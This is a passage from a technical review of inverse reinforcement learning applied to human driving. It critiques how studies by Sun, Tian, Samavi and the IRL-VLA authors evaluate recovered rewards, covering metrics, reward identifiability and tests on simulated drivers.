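Hierarchical IRL has the best total but is the worst of the three at predicting what the driver did. Its error of 0.112 corresponds to a typical probability of 67% for the recorded motion, compared with 76% for the neural network. It does best on the other two parts of the total, which weight mistakes by how serious the researchers consider them. That weighting may be right for a car that has to avoid accidents, but it makes the total weaker evidence about the human's reward.

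Sun and colleagues also measured the distance between predicted and recorded paths, which averaged 0.62 metres over 20 test trajectories. This isn't comparable with Huang's 2.07 metres, because Sun's figure is the average error along a three-second path, while Huang's is the error at the end of a five-second one.

Drivers in a merge also respond to what they think the other driver will do. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, model this as a number of reasoning steps. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects, a level-1 driver assumes the others are at level 0, and so on. Their algorithm infers each driver's level together with the rewards. They trained it on 30 recorded forced merges, in which one driver's lane is about to end, and tested it on another 15.

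They compared it with two learners that fix the interaction in advance. One assumes that everybody reasons one step ahead. The other, of a kind that Sun and colleagues had used, assigns leader and follower roles and lets each driver know the other's actual path:

| Learner | Distance to recorded paths | Agreement on yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Infers reasoning levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Fixes one reasoning step | 17.38 | 73% |
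| Fixes leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

The percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 of the 15 test merges. Flipping a coin would get at least 9 right about 30% of the time, so the last result is hardly better than guessing. Such a study should also report the accuracy of always predicting the more common decision.

Each learner drove with its own reward and its own model of how drivers interact. The large differences are good evidence that the first combination predicts merges better, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the reward. Driving with each recovered reward under each interaction model would separate the effects of the reward and the interaction model.

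### Rewards that fit equally well

The three learners inferred different rewards for the same drivers. With inferred reasoning levels, the weights for the driver who had right of way emphasised progress and comfort. With one fixed reasoning step, they emphasised safety and comfort. With fixed roles, 15 runs from random starting weights produced two groups of weights, one emphasising safety and the other progress. Tian and colleagues prefer the first result partly because it agrees with their experience that drivers with right of way leave safety to others. That is plausible, but the recordings can't confirm it.

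Even two rewards that share a driver model and predict ordinary merges equally well can lead to opposite behaviour in an emergency. Suppose a merging driver has two safe plans, worth −2 and −3, and a third plan that would be worth −1 if it didn't end in a crash. One candidate reward subtracts 10 for a crash and the other subtracts 100. Later, a lorry stops suddenly ahead. Braking costs 5 and still ends in a crash, while swerving onto the verge avoids the crash but costs 30:

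| | Crash penalty 10 | Crash penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge: probability of the best plan | 73.10% | 73.11% |
| Emergency: value of braking | −15 | −105 |
| Emergency: value of swerving | −30 | −30 |
| Emergency: best action | brake | swerve |

If the two rewards start out equally probable, 1,000 recorded merges without a crash would make the second only about 1.1 times as probable as the first. None of the four checks on ordinary driving could tell them apart in practice, because both rewards predict nearly identical trajectories, statistics and decisions. Telling them apart requires scenes where avoiding a crash means giving up something else. Such scenes are rare in recordings, but people could drive them safely in a simulator.

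Huang and colleagues fixed the crash weight at −10 instead of learning it, because this predicted the recordings better. Their reward may therefore describe ordinary motorway driving well, but its trade-off between crashing and everything else is partly their choice. They also caution that they used the reward only to rank candidate trajectories, and that further work has to establish whether the reward is enough to drive a car by itself.

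### Recovering a known reward first

Many researchers test their method on simulated drivers with known rewards before applying it to human drivers. For example, the lane-change study in *Accounting for Unpredictability in Autonomous Driving Behaviour* (Samavi, 2021) approaches the human data in steps.

The first step used a small control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, for which CIOC's approximation is exact. The true weights were 0.005 and 0.045, and the learner recovered both almost perfectly. Random noise in the demonstrator's actions made the estimates worse, but more demonstrations improved them.

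For the second step, Samavi used five sets of reward weights to simulate lane changes in six scenes built by averaging the NGSIM recordings. Trajectories from the recovered rewards differed from these demonstrations by 0.053 feet (1.6 centimetres) on average. On held-out human lane changes, the same basic reward was off by 10.07 feet, nearly 200 times as much.

The gap shows that the human drivers differed from the simulated ones in some way that matters. They may care about features that the reward lacks, plan differently or be less consistent. The recordings also contain measurement errors. The success with simulated drivers makes a basic programming error or an ineffective search less likely to explain the gap.

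The simulated test doesn't fully cover the method as used on people, however, because Samavi changed a setting between the two. The learner multiplies the whole reward by a fixed coefficient, which was a million for the simulated drivers and 1 for the human ones. On the human data, 1 gave the smallest trajectory errors. For the simulated data, a million was large enough to work well and small enough to avoid numerical problems. On one simulated dataset, the coefficient had a large effect on the recovered weights:

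| | Lane position (fixed) | Speed | Steering rate | Distance to other cars | Trajectory error (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 1 | 1 | 60.8 | 21.2 | 389.7 | 1.64 |
| Coefficient 100,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 0.04 |

With the smaller coefficient, the other weights were 20 to 47 times too large relative to lane position. This is probably because the simulated drivers optimised perfectly, and CIOC uses larger weights to represent a more consistent driver. The lane weight couldn't grow, so only the others did. Human drivers are less consistent, so the weights learned from them may be less distorted, but the simulated test can't establish that. It does show that weights can be badly wrong even when the trajectory error is 1.64 feet, far below any error achieved on the combined human data.

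The trajectory errors may also be too low, because the optimiser that produced each comparison trajectory started from the demonstration and may have stopped at a nearby local optimum.

Tian and colleagues also began with simulated drivers, using 30 interactions in a driving scene and 30 in a version of Pac-Man. They report high correlations between the true and learned weights. Correlation is a weak measure here because it doesn't change when every weight rises by the same amount. The weights (1, 2, 3) and (101, 102, 103) correlate perfectly, but a driver with the first set cares three times as much about the third feature as about the first, while a driver with the second set cares about them almost equally.

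The simulated drivers followed the same reasoning model as the learner, so Tian and colleagues rightly call their comparison with the other two learners a sanity check. Also simulating drivers who follow the other two learners' models would show what weights each learner produces when its model is wrong.

In general, the first stage supports the claim that the method can recover people's weights if they act as the learner assumes, care about the listed features and provide similar data. For this claim to be useful, the simulation should match the second stage in number of recordings, noise and settings. After the second stage, researchers can also simulate drivers who use the weights recovered from people, place them in the recorded scenes and run the inference again. If the inference doesn't recover those weights, the recordings weren't informative enough to determine them.

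The Toronto work set out to test whether drivers keep further away from unpredictable cars. A later version, *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* by Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, compared rewards with and without features for unpredictability. On 163 test lane changes from the United States and Germany, the extra features reduced the trajectory error by an average of 5.86%. The error fell in all seven groups of recordings, which supports including the features in a predictor. But the paper measures unpredictability by another model's prediction errors, which could also be larger for cars that are braking or changing lane. Drivers might be reacting to those manoeuvres rather than to unpredictability.

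### Rewards trained to predict a driving score

Some recent reward models have a known target because their designers train them to reproduce a published driving score. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to train a driving system that plans trajectories from camera images. The reward model's target is EPDMS, a score from the NAVSIM driving benchmark that combines nine measures, including collisions, traffic-light compliance, progress and comfort.

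The reward model receives camera images and a proposed trajectory, and predicts eight of the nine measures. It learns to match the values that a rule-based simulator computes, and combines its predictions using the benchmark's weights. Jiang and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning, but the model doesn't infer what drivers want from how they drive. The simulator scores trajectories from both human recordings and the driving system itself.

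The simulator can also score new trajectories, so researchers can check this reward model with the correlations and rankings used for simulated drivers, including on trajectories that the trained driving system prefers. The trained system came second in a 2025 driving competition with an EPDMS of 45.0, which is good evidence that the model can usefully replace the simulator during training.

Neither result would show that EPDMS is what drivers care about. Its measures for lane keeping and time to collision are pass or fail, so a driver who barely passes gets the same marks as one who leaves plenty of room. Levine and Koltun's aggressive and evasive drivers differ in this kind of preference. Researchers could use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to test the score against drivers' own preference rankings.
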